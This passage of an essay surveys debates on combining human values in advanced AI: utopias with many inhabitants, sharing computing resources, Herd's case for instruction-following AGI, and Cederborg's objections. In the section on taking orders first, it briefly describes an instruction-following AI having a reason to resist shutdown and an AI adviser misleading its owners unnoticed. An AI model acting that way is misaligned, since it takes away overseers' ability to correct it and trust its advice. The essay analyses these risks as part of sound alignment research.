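Even peaceful utopias would have inhabitants besides their owners. Roko expects most people to want a world full of others with themselves at the top, and if those others are conscious, their interests count too. Children born there may not know that they can leave. One comment quotes an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about a world of separate communities, where a central government sets strict rules for raising children and makes sure every child learns about the other communities and how to leave their own. This safeguard seems reasonable, but it imposes one shared value on every community.

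Someone also has to divide the resources. One commenter suggested giving everyone an equal share of computing power, which applies the equal-weights rule to resources. If newborns also get a share, people with many children reduce everyone else's, but if newborns get none, they depend on what their parents choose to give them.

### Taking orders first

Developers could also postpone deciding how to combine human values. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* predicts that the first AIs with broadly human-level abilities will be built to follow instructions, or to do what a person means and check with them first. Developers then wouldn't have to specify human values precisely, and could use each AI's help to keep it under control as it became more capable. Mistakes would also be easier to correct, because people could clarify what they meant.

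A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd thought aligning AI to follow instructions would be harder than it had seemed but was even more likely to happen. Herd called instruction-following the main target that developers already pursue, and concluded that researchers should study how it could fail. One difficulty is that an instruction-following AI has to put new instructions ahead of old ones, or nobody could change what it was doing. It then has a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't receive new instructions while off.

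An AI that takes orders removes the need to combine values only if one person gives the orders. If Chloe controls the region's AI and tells it to restore the wilderness, Ana and Ben have a weight of zero unless the law or the AI's rules protect them. If all three control it, they need a way to decide which instructions to give. A commenter on Herd's post asked whether people could eventually just tell such an AI to do the right thing. To follow that instruction, the AI would need an answer to every question its makers had put off.

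Cederborg objects to the whole strategy, arguing that the AI's owners must again choose whom to serve when they decide what to build next, and that they can't simply hand that choice to the AI. Using the AI as an adviser is also risky. If its idea of what explaining means is slightly wrong, it could convince its owners to adopt a terrible plan without either side noticing.

He also doesn't think an obedient AI would necessarily give people plenty of time. Suppose the United Nations Security Council controls an AI that has shut down every rival project. Its members agree on how a more powerful successor should combine people's values, but they want to study the plan further. Then a new political movement looks likely to take power in one of the five countries with a veto. The other members must launch the successor now or risk losing the chance for good.

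Those who put instruction-following first can fairly reply that researchers are scarce and should begin with the systems companies are building now. That justifies giving the later question less attention, but not ignoring it. The flaw Cederborg found in Yudkowsky's parliament of delegates had gone unnoticed for seven years, and a government about to lose its veto would have less time than that to find the next one.
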